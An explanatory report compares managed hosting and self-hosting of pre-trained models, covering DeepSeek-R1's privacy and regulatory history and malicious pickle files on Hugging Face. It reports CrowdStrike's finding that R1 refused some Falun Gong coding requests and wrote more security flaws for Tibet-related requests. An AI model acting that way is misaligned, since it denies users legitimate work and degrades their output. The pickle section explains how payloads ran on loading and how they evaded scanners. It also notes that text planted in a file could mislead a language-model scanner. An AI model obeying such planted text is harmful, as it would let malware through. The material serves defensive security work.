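# Running a pre-trained model: managed hosting, self-hosting and the risks of each

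## Managed hosting and self-hosting: what each consists of

A pre-trained model is an AI model that someone else has trained, which a user can run as it is or after some adjustment. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, which a program must load into memory and compute with to produce answers. Anyone who wants to use a pre-trained model therefore has to decide who runs that program.

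Under managed hosting, a company called the host runs the model, and the user sends requests over a network. The host may or may not have trained the model. In one form, the managed API, the host chooses and runs everything and the user only sends requests. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program asks another for something. In the other form, the managed endpoint, the user picks a model and a cloud company builds and runs a server for it in the user's account.

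Self-hosting means downloading the weights and running them with software that the user installs and maintains, regardless of who owns the hardware. A person who rents a machine in a data center and sets up their own server software on it is self-hosting, because they have to fix any faults in that software.

The model's developer limits the choice between managed hosting and self-hosting. Many companies keep their weights private, so their models are usually available only through a managed API. Developers of open-weight models release the weights but, as Google Cloud notes, not always the training data or training code. Google's catalog also includes an intermediate case, proprietary models from partner companies that a customer can run on a managed endpoint but cannot export.

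### What a model repository holds

Self-hosters usually start at a model hub, a website that stores models for download. Hugging Face, which runs the largest one, counts more than two million models there. Each model has a repository, a folder that holds its files and their history. Every change is a "commit" with its own identifier, so a user can download the files exactly as they were on a given day.

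The weights take up nearly all the space, in one file or several. Older repositories often store them as pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when someone opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only numbers and a short description of them. *Loading models*, Hugging Face's guide to its widely used Transformers library, says the library picks the safetensors file whenever a repository has one. A third format, GGUF, packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file for use on a personal machine.

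A settings file accompanies the weights and lists the model's type, number of layers, vocabulary size and usually the number format of the weights. A second, optional settings file holds the publisher's recommendations for generating text. The tokenizer is a set of rules and a table for splitting text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and giving each token a number.

The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so the text has to mark where the user's message ends and the answer should begin. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models that different teams made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One model's format puts a marker before and after each user message, and the other's puts a label before every turn. Either model gives much worse answers when it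 receives the other's format. If the marker that opens the answer is missing, the model may also continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Some repositories also hold Python code. For common model types, the code that does the arithmetic is in the Transformers library, which reads the type from the settings file and uses the matching implementation. The library has no implementation of a new design yet, so the publisher can include one in the repository (jifengwu2k, 2026, *Hugging Face Model Repositories*). The user must then set an option named `trust_remote_code`, which lets the library download the publisher's code and run it on the user's machine. Hugging Face scans repositories for malware but still advises caution with this option.

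### From files to an answer

To run the model in a repository, a machine also needs libraries that implement the model's arithmetic. It usually needs a graphics processor (GPU), a driver that lets the operating system use the GPU, and a toolkit such as Nvidia's CUDA that runs on top of the driver. Most people who serve a model to more than one program add an inference server, which loads the weights once and then answers requests. vLLM is popular in data centers, and Ollama is popular on personal computers.

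When a request comes in, the server applies the chat template, converts the resulting text into token numbers and runs them through the model. The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The server picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Sampling settings govern how it picks. A low "temperature", for example, favors the most probable token. Many users never change the default settings. In vLLM, these are the publisher's recommended settings from the repository unless the operator turns this off, according to the project's server guide, *OpenAI-Compatible Server*.

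Memory decides which machines can do the work. The weights take up their number times the bits per weight, divided by eight:

- 8 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB
- 8 billion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 GB

Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but loses some accuracy.

The server also needs working memory. While it writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recomputing them. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, calculates the memory needed for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits the weights occupy 14.90 GiB (the same 16 GB, counted in units of 2³⁰ bytes), and a text of 32,768 tokens adds 4.5 GiB, which is more than the weights themselves would occupy at 4 bits. All users of a server share one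 copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, so ten texts of that length at once would need 45 GiB. Raschka leaves out temporary buffers and other overhead, and cautions that the total alone is not enough to tell whether a model fits on a given GPU.

Loading a model can take more memory than running it. In the basic procedure, the library first creates the model with random weights and then reads in the real ones, so the machine briefly holds two copies. Hugging Face has an option that avoids this by starting with a model structure that contains no weights. The same option can place weights that do not fit on the GPU in ordinary memory or on disk, where access is slower.

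### One request by three routes

Suppose a lawyer wants a three-sentence summary of a contract from an open-weight model with 8 billion weights.

With a **managed API**, the lawyer opens an account with a host, receives an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer) and sends the contract with the name of the model. The host has already chosen the machine, the inference server, the number format of the weights and the default sampling settings. It checks the key, applies the chat template, runs the model, returns the summary and typically charges by the token. The host's machines process the contract in readable form. The lawyer is also a tenant, one of several customers whose work runs on the host's systems, and the host is responsible for keeping tenants apart. For instance, inference servers save time by storing and reusing work from earlier prompts, which an attacker on a shared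 server could exploit to guess other people's prompts. vLLM has an option to prevent this by mixing a secret string into the store. The lawyer cannot see whether the host has turned such an option on.

A request identifies the model by name, but the host decides which weights and settings to run under that name. A silent update is a change in a hosted model's behavior that the host does not disclose.

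To set up a **managed endpoint**, the lawyer, or a colleague with some technical skill, opens a cloud company's catalog, chooses the model, accepts its license and deploys it with a button. Google Cloud offers this in Model Garden, the catalog of the platform long known as Vertex AI and now also sold as Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The user may choose the machine, the GPUs and the container image, a package containing the inference server and the libraries it needs. Google's defaults apply to anything the user doesn't choose. Google then starts the container, loads the weights and opens an address in the user's own project where the lawyer can send the contract.

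The container in Google's sample code for a larger model includes an inference server (Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM), CUDA 12.8, Ubuntu 24.04 and Python 3.12, according to its label, which gives a build date in June 2025. A self-hoster has to find a working combination of these components. The sample also requests eight GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, although the model's 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fill only about 70 GB. The extra capacity presumably increases speed and provides working memory for many users at once.

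Microsoft's equivalent is managed compute, part of its Foundry platform. According to Hugging Face (2026), the two companies update a catalog of Hugging Face models there every week, and Microsoft stores the weights in its own cloud and builds and scans the software that runs them. Unlike Microsoft's pay-per-token service, which charges for input and output text, managed compute is billed by the hour for the GPUs, so an endpoint can cost money even when nobody is using it (Microsoft, 2026).

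**Self-hosting.** The lawyer's technician does the following:

1. The technician finds a machine with enough GPU memory, owned or rented, and installs the driver.
2. They install the libraries and an inference server, or download a container image that the server's developers have prepared.
3. They choose a repository and a version of it. By default Hugging Face supplies the current state of the "main" branch, which the publisher can change at any time. Pinning means asking for one exact version by its commit identifier, and not by name alone.
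4. They start the server. With vLLM this takes a single command, after which the program fetches the files and loads the weights. If the repository contains its own code, the technician decides whether to let it run.
5. They decide who can reach the server. vLLM accepts an API key, but the developers warn that the key protects only some of the server's addresses, and that one of the unprotected ones, `/invocations`, gives the same access to the model. They recommend putting a separate gateway program in front.
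6. The lawyer sends the contract, which never leaves machines that the lawyer's firm controls.

Applications send nearly the same request to a managed model as to a self-hosted one. vLLM copies the format of OpenAI's API, and Microsoft accepts that format for many models on its managed compute. Switching between hosting options can be as simple as changing an address and a key, which makes it easy to overlook how many duties shift between the provider and the user.

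### Who is responsible for each layer

| Layer | Managed API | Managed endpoint | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Host selects and stores it | User selects it; host usually supplies the copy | User selects, downloads and checks it |
| Loading code | Host | Host, though the user's choice of model may bring in the publisher's code | User, including whether the publisher's code may run |
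| Libraries and drivers | Host | Host builds them into a container; user may choose which one | User |
| Inference server | Host | Host supplies the program; user chooses the machine's size | User |
| Network access | Host runs the address; user guards the key | User decides who may connect; host runs the controls | User |
| Logs of requests and answers | Host, within its terms of service | User sets what to keep in the account; host runs the storage | User |
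| Version | Host, which may change it | User chooses model and container; host may withdraw either | User, by pinning |

In the middle column, the provider and the user share the duties, though the terms companies use can obscure this. Google calls the models on its managed endpoints "self-deployed", although the usual deployment runs Google's container on Google's machines. Google Cloud also says it scans the catalog's models and their containers for security problems, while users who download a model are responsible for this themselves.

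The line between managed hosting and self-hosting is even less clear when customers supply their own container. Google Cloud lists four ways to serve an open model: a managed API, deployment from the catalog, a ready-made container from Google, and a container that the customer has built around vLLM. In the last case, the customer is responsible for the server and its libraries, as in self-hosting, but Google still runs the machine and the endpoint. This option therefore counts as self-hosting in the table's software rows and as managed hosting in most of the others.

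### What developers find hard about reuse

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, interviewed twelve practitioners who had each published models on the hub, which then held about 60,000. They concluded that the models' most problematic property was reproducibility, meaning the ability to get the accuracy and speed that the publisher had reported. Nine of the twelve said that actual performance often differed from the claims, and two had followed a publisher's steps, down to the hardware, without reaching the published results. The interviewees wanted to know the hardware and training settings, and they thought that an environment image, a ready-made package of the software setup, would help. One also objected to hosted services because they did not want to send a sensitive dataset through Hugging Face's API. All twelve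 were prolific contributors, and most adapted models by further training, so the interviews can show that the problem exists but not how common it is among people who only want to run a model.

An environment image also helps keep a model usable as other software changes. In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024), Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues observe that a model shared as files and code tends to become harder to use, typically more than a year or two after publication but sometimes sooner, because operating systems, Python and its packages change. Sometimes the model still runs but gives completely different outputs. The researchers put 33 models that predict properties of materials on Garden-AI, a hosting service that stores each model in a container with its software and lets scientists call it with a few lines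 of Python.

More recently, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *From Release to Adoption*, read 840 problem reports from 31 open-source projects that build models into ordinary software, and found 915 difficulties. The largest groups were 178 difficulties in using the model, such as input in the wrong shape, and 172 cases of poor or slow output. The software environment accounted for 118, including 42 conflicts between versions of libraries, Python, the model or the operating system. Documentation and hardware accounted for 115 each, and the hardware group included 49 problems with memory and 30 with starting or managing devices, such as a CUDA device that the software could not find. Another 111 concerned the model's files and settings, including 37 cases of missing files, and the remaining 106 were requests for new functions.

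Reports about models took 40 days on average to close, compared with 26 days for other reports from the same projects. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and a few very old reports, including one open for 1,260 days, raise the average.

A host would handle much of the trouble with software, hardware and files, which make up 344 of the 915 difficulties. It would help less with poor output or badly shaped input. Managed APIs also introduce problems. Eighteen of the difficulties arose in calls to remote services, mostly from failed authorization, but also from usage limits and dropped connections. That figure doesn't measure how often hosted models fail, because the researchers chose their projects from a collection of software that reuses downloadable models.

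## DeepSeek-R1 from its developer, from other hosts and as a download

How a user reaches a model also determines who holds the text they send. DeepSeek-R1 is a good example because people could use it by every route almost from the start. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek offered it through an app, a website and a managed API, and also published the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Within days Microsoft, Amazon and other companies were offering R1 from their own data centers.

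### DeepSeek's own service

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), citing DeepSeek's website, reported that the DeepSeek app collects everything users type, their chat histories, the files they upload, and information about their location, devices and networks. DeepSeek sends this data to processors in China and stores it on servers there.

According to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without asking or telling users. The data included the full text of prompts, and one recipient was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, part of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said the transfers were for cloud services, security and improving the interface. The regulator thought those purposes did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek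 blocked new transfers from 10 April 2025.

DeepSeek's privacy policy did not mention these transfers. It did claim the right to collect users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", but DeepSeek told the Korean investigators that it had drafted that passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data.

On 29 January 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the whole internet. Its researchers first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for less common ports, the numbered entry points through which a machine accepts connections, and found two that led to the database, which had no password. According to Fortune (2025), this took them minutes.

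One table held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January. They contained chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could run any command on the database and, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did no more than list the contents and alert DeepSeek, which promptly closed off access. Wiz did not report whether anyone else had got in first, but its researchers found the database within minutes, so others could have found it too.

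The exposure had nothing to do with R1 itself. Any company that logs conversations could make the same mistake, and its users could not notice or fix it. Conversations with R1 on another company's machines, or on the user's own, were not in that database.

### Regulators and the hosted service

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), describes the exchange that led to the decision. The Garante sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But its website still worked for people who had already registered. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and was therefore subject to the GDPR. On 30 January it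 ordered DeepSeek's two companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately.

The Garante based its order partly on storage in China, which it treated as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. It also found that DeepSeek had not answered its questions properly, had published its privacy policy only in English, had not given a legal basis for each use of the data, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. The order applies to DeepSeek's app, website and related services. It would not stop an Italian company from running the downloaded weights, because DeepSeek processes no data in that case.

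Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The notices were not binding, and neither company removed the app.

Lawyers disagree about the basis of the Berlin case. Meike Kamp, the commissioner, called the transfer of user data to China unlawful. The GDPR allows transfers to a country outside the EU if the EU has recognized that country's protection as adequate or the company provides equivalent safeguards. The EU has not recognized China's protection as adequate, and Kamp did not find DeepSeek's evidence of safeguards convincing. Christakis and Raj reply that the GDPR's transfer rules do not apply here, because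 under guidelines from the EU's data protection board, a company outside the EU that collects data directly from people inside it is not making a "transfer" in the legal sense. DeepSeek would still have to process data lawfully, keep it secure and explain what it does with it, so they consider the Italian reasoning more precise.

DeepSeek cooperated more readily in South Korea. It removed its app from stores there on 15 February 2025, appointed a local representative, and published a Korean privacy policy. The app returned on 28 April, after DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations, which included deleting the data it had already sent abroad. In Europe, DeepSeek added a section on European law to its policy in February and named a representative in late May. Christakis and Raj report that, as of 29 January 2026, the Italian ban was still in force, the app was still in German stores,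 and DeepSeek still stated in its policy that it stores data in China.

Governments have also restricted DeepSeek for their own staff. The broadest American measure became public in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced that civilian federal agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order's printed text has an earlier release date, 24 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the order to 26 June. Agencies can request an exception in writing if they have a "compelling justification", such as a critical task they could not otherwise do. The order does not cover national security systems and, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*,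 does not affect private computers or personal use.

DHS's main concern was data, and its argument doesn't apply to a copy of R1 on an agency's own server. In a passage quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), DHS tied the collection of personal details to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", where creating an account may also let the company track users' devices. DHS also warned that prompts could end up in China, where the state has wide powers to obtain companies' data.

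DHS also wrote that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would be a risk wherever they run. But the security research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app, which self-hosters don't install.

The ban nevertheless covers much more than the data argument supports. Bot Mutiny quotes the notice as including third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems broad enough to cover R1 on an American cloud. Such products can be hard to identify, because a company can build R1 into its software without saying so.

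### R1 from another host

When Microsoft or Amazon runs R1, the weights come from DeepSeek but the prompts go to Microsoft's or Amazon's machines. Both companies promise not to share customers' prompts with the developers of the models in their catalogs or use the prompts to train those models. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that Microsoft did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, partly because of where the data goes. Microsoft was selling access to R1 at the time, which was consistent with the ban because the app sends data to DeepSeek and Microsoft's copy of R1 does not.

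Customers have to take these promises partly on trust, as DeepSeek's users do, but they are dealing with a different company, under different laws and with a different contract to enforce. A European firm that moves from DeepSeek to an American host still relies on a foreign company, although the large clouds usually let customers choose the region where their data is processed.

The host also decides whether to use content filters, which are programs that check prompts and answers separately from the model. Microsoft put its filter on R1 by default and let customers opt out. Amazon recommended that customers add its filtering tool, which they configure themselves. If a request to a hosted R1 fails, the host's filter may have blocked it or the model may have refused it because of its training, and the user may not be able to tell which.

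The magazine Wired tried to separate the two kinds of censorship in January 2025. It put politically sensitive questions to R1 in DeepSeek's app, on the American host Together AI, and on one of its own computers using Ollama. In the app, R1 began a long answer about how China treats journalists, including censorship and detention. Shortly before the answer was complete, a message suggesting math, coding or logic replaced it. This was a filter in DeepSeek's service, and using R1 outside the app avoided it. But the copies running elsewhere still gave evasive or slanted answers on some Chinese political topics, which points to the training. Wired asked only a few questions, so its test shows that both kinds of censorship exist but not how often each occurs.

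Some hosts also alter the weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had trained further to answer questions on topics censored in China. DeepSeek's license allows this, so two hosts' versions of "R1" can answer political questions differently.

### R1 as a download

Users who run the model on their own machine can keep every prompt and answer there, so DeepSeek does not learn that they asked anything. They can also disconnect the machine from the internet after the download.

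The full R1 has 671 billion weights, stored mostly at 8 bits each, so they fill about 671 GB. That is far more than a personal computer can hold in memory, so most people who want to run the full model privately must rent a machine and trust the rental company not to look at what is on it. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The smaller ones fit on a good laptop. They have R1 in their names, but they are different models and usually weaker, so a test of one of them is weak evidence about the full R1.

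Some data may still leave the machine. A chat program with web search, for instance, sends its search terms to a search company. The inference server may also write prompts to a log file, depending on its settings, and that file needs the same protection as the documents in the prompts.

The weights cannot send anything to China on their own, because DeepSeek's safetensors files hold no code. DeepSeek's repository also contains Python code, but a cautious user can avoid running it by using an inference server, such as vLLM, that has its own implementation of the model.

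A downloaded copy of R1 keeps the behavior the model learned in training. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of the full R1 weights, which it ran itself so that filters in DeepSeek's service would not affect the results. When asked to write code, R1 produced serious security flaws in 19% of its answers to ordinary requests, and in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a full plan in its reasoning. A self-hoster who checks only for data leaks would miss these problems.

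A downloaded copy of R1 also stays the same, whereas DeepSeek has several times changed the model behind the API name deepseek-chat.

### What hosts log, and for how long

Most hosts keep a copy of each prompt to investigate abuse and faults, and some use it to train later models. The terms often differ between products from the same company, so a user cannot tell from the host's name alone how long it will keep their text.

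OpenAI's terms show how much such terms can differ, and a lawsuit tested them in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's articles. The Times and other plaintiffs wanted to examine ChatGPT's answers for evidence, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered temporary chats, which users had reason to think would be deleted, and API outputs for paying customers. According to the law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can be important evidence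 once a lawsuit begins. OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider, but she refused a few days later because she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

The order did not cover every customer. In OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the company set out its usual terms and who was exempt:

| Product | OpenAI's usual terms | Under the order |
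|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides what to keep; deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days | Covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; deleted ones go within 30 days | Exempt |
| API | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Covered |
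| API with zero data retention | Never logs inputs or outputs | Exempt |

OpenAI had to keep the data but did not have to give all of it to the plaintiffs. It stored the logs separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them. It also argued that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, but those commitments had always included an exception for legal requirements, which few users had probably thought about before 2025.

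The two sides settled that dispute, so the order ended without a ruling that it had been wrong. On 9 October 2025 the judge approved an agreement that released OpenAI from having to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI says the stored data comes from April to September 2025. April is earlier than the order, presumably because chats from the previous 30 days were still waiting for deletion when it arrived.

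In the same lawsuit, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million older ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

### The case for the hosts

The preservation order shows an advantage of zero data retention. Customers who had it were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. With a 30-day limit, a court can order the host to keep logs before they are deleted. But zero retention leaves the host with less information when a customer reports a fault or someone misuses the service. At OpenAI it also required an amendment to the customer's contract, so a person with an ordinary ChatGPT account could not switch it on.

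Business contracts offer other protections. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, while consumers have to opt out in their settings. Large hosts also pay outside auditors to check their security against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which cover who may open customer data and how the company records access, among other things. Audits make it more likely that someone has checked for an open database before a stranger finds it, though they cannot rule out mistakes. A small firm with one technician would struggle to match this level of checking.

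Self-hosting does not remove the legal risk either. A company that runs R1 on its own server may have to preserve its logs, and even hand them over, if it becomes involved in a lawsuit. But it learns of the demand directly and can answer it with its own lawyers, whereas OpenAI's customers depended on OpenAI to object for them.

Self-hosting does not remove the risk of a leak either. Wiz found a DeepSeek service that accepted connections from anywhere without a password. A technician can make the same mistake with an inference server or its log files, and many owners of private model servers have done so. The contracts and prompts on the machine are then as easy to read as DeepSeek's chats were, and there may be no security company looking for the problem.

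## Malicious pickle files on Hugging Face

Self-hosting keeps prompts away from a hosting company, but it means opening files uploaded by strangers. A weight file in pickle format can contain instructions as well as numbers, and Python runs those instructions as it opens the file. An attacker who publishes a model in this format can run a program on the computer of anyone who loads it, with that user's access to files and passwords.

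With a managed API, the host opens the weight file, so the user's computer is not at risk. Self-hosters open the file themselves and take the risk directly. A managed endpoint can also load a pickle file if the user picks a model that has one.

### How opening a file runs code

Pickle saves a Python object, such as a list or a trained model, as a series of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding it. When a program loads the file, a part of Python called the pickle machine carries out the opcodes in order. It keeps its results on a stack, a pile where new items go on top.

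Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* starts with a file that stores one sentence, "data I want to share with a friend". It contains five instructions:

1. PROTO sets the version of the pickle format, here version 4.
2. FRAME gives the length of the block of data that follows.
3. SHORT_BINUNICODE puts the sentence on the stack.
4. MEMOIZE stores a reference to it, in case the same object comes up again.
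5. STOP ends the process and returns whatever is on top of the stack.

None of these can do any harm. But a model contains more complicated objects than a sentence, and Python often needs to call a function to rebuild them. For example, a library might save a block of weights as the name of a function that reads weights from disk, together with the name of the file to read. Pickle has two more opcodes for this. GLOBAL imports a function by name from the Python software on the machine, and REDUCE calls it with the arguments on the stack. Ordinary pickle doesn't restrict which function that can be.

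A pickle file can't contain new functions, only the names of existing ones, but these include Python's built-in `exec`, which runs any text as a program. An attacker can store a program as text in the file and have REDUCE pass it to `exec`. Hugging Face demonstrated this by inserting a harmless instruction that prints a line on the screen. When the guide's example program opened the altered file, the inserted line appeared before the friend's message. The extra code had run before the program received its data, and the data arrived intact. Loading such a model is therefore enough to run the attacker's code, even if the model is never used.

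Even GLOBAL alone is risky, because importing a Python module can run code inside it, as the security company Trail of Bits explains in *Never a dill moment* (2021).

PyTorch, the library most models use for their arithmetic, saves weights with pickle by default, usually in a ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the archive stores the weights as separate plain files, and a file called `data.pkl` holds the pickled instructions for assembling them. The dangerous part can therefore be a tiny share of a multi-gigabyte download.

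### The nullifAI models

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious pickle files, and named the technique nullifAI. The payload was a reverse shell, a program that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and take commands from it. It adapted to the victim's operating system and used a fixed internet address. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe.

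Picklescan, the hub's tool for checking pickle files, probably missed the two models because the attacker had packed them in the 7z format instead of the ZIP format PyTorch uses. It apparently did not look inside the archives. PyTorch's usual loading function, `torch.load`, could not open a 7z archive either, so a victim would presumably have had to unpack the file by hand first, which made the attack less likely to succeed. The models also did not imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a campaign.

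The pickle data inside the archive was also broken after the payload, so Python ran the payload but could not finish rebuilding the object. ReversingLabs tested this case with its own pickle file, which wrote a line of text to disk, and a copy with one stray opcode inserted just before STOP. Picklescan flagged the intact file, but on the broken copy it reported an error and did not mention the dangerous function. Python also reported an error when it opened the broken copy, but only after writing the text file to disk.

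Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, but Python executes each opcode as it reaches it. A payload at the start of a file therefore runs before Python reaches a fault near the end. The error would look like a damaged download, so few users would suspect that someone else now controlled their machine.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan so that it also detects threats in broken files.

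### The LoRA files of May 2026

A LoRA file holds a small set of adjustments to an existing model, for instance to give an image generator a particular style. On 5 May 2026, the researcher Hala Ali reported that the repository test-lora-weights held two LoRA files with malicious pickle instructions. In *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026), Ali describes opening them with `torch.load` in a controlled environment and recording what they did.

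The payload collected the computer's name, the current user and the operating system version. It read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the accounts on a Linux machine, and collected the environment variables, which are settings that the system passes to programs. Many people keep API keys and passwords in environment variables, so these were probably the most valuable data it could reach. The payload also opened encrypted connections to four outside addresses. Ali says the data may have been stolen but does not report what the connections carried.

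The repository's name suggests a test, and it may have been one, but anyone who loaded the files would still have exposed their secrets. Ali advised people who had done so to replace every key and password that their environment variables might have held. Hugging Face had already flagged the files as unsafe when Ali wrote the report. Ali concludes that scanners which only read files are not enough, but in this case the warning was correct, and the weak point was that anyone could still download the files.

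### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with two tools. ClamAV is a general antivirus program that does not cover pickle attacks. Picklescan lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and the hub highlights suspicious ones next to the file's name. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog also scan models there. Hugging Face warns that its own scanning isn't foolproof and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

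Scanners that work from a list of dangerous functions miss any that are not on it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, ran ModelScan, a widely used scanner of this kind, on 84 malicious files, and it missed nine. Five used functions that were not on the list, and three fetched their harmful code from elsewhere during loading. The ninth hid its payload after an early STOP instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. Python would also stop there, so the payload would need a second malicious file to trigger it.

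A scanner also has to find the pickle data. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle file to the hub under several names. Picklescan recognized it when the name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but labeled it "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.skops`.

Scanners also flag harmless files. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, tested Picklescan on 697 harmless files, and it flagged 177. They also looked at the hub's own labels on 8,859 pickle files from popular recent repositories. A third were labelled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe", and when the researchers inspected those 21 by hand, all were harmless. Most of the 21 were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which use a Python function called `getattr` to get part of an object by name. Attackers use the same function, and the scanners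 judge by the function's name alone. People who often see warnings on good models will probably start to ignore them.

The false alarms also make it hard to count the malicious models. Digregorio and colleagues report that Protect AI had flagged 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but these are not confirmed attacks. They also cite a study that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring the hub, which is probably closer to the real scale.

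Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, to judge how a file uses a function and not only which function it names. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO calls the same loading function that the user would, such as `torch.load`, so it finds exactly the pickle data that the user's program would open. It intercepts the data before Python can run it.
2. It simulates the opcodes. When one would import, call or change something outside a list of safe functions, DITTO only records the operation and its arguments.
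3. It discards the records that have no connection to a suspicious function. This shortens the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000.
4. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads what is left and judges whether the file is rebuilding a model or attacking the computer. It also gives its reasons, which a person can check against the record.

In a test on 1,051 files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious ones in each of three runs and flagged, on average, 7 of the 959 harmless ones. Picklescan caught every malicious file it could read, but it also flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO took about four seconds per file, while the older scanners took a fraction of a second.

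Two of the malicious files used a trick that the researchers had themselves discovered. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table and then use the number, so it never imports the dangerous function by name. ModelScan passed both files as clean. Picklescan flagged them only because it did not recognize the module that holds the table.

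DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses as a judge. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of DeepSeek's model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also write text into the pickle file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught this attack in the researchers' preliminary tests, but a determined attacker would try many versions. Earlier scanners had already found most of the malicious files in the benchmark, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that DITTO would catch attacks designed to evade it.

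### PyTorch's restricted loader

A scan checks a file before it is opened but does not limit what the file can do when the user opens it. A restricted loader blocks every function that is not on an approved list as the file opens. In 2021 Trail of Bits found that none of the machine-learning libraries it inspected did this. PyTorch added a restricted loader in 2022, under the setting `weights_only`, and made it the default in version 2.6. It allows only the few functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and some simple types, so a payload that relies on `exec` would fail at its first import.

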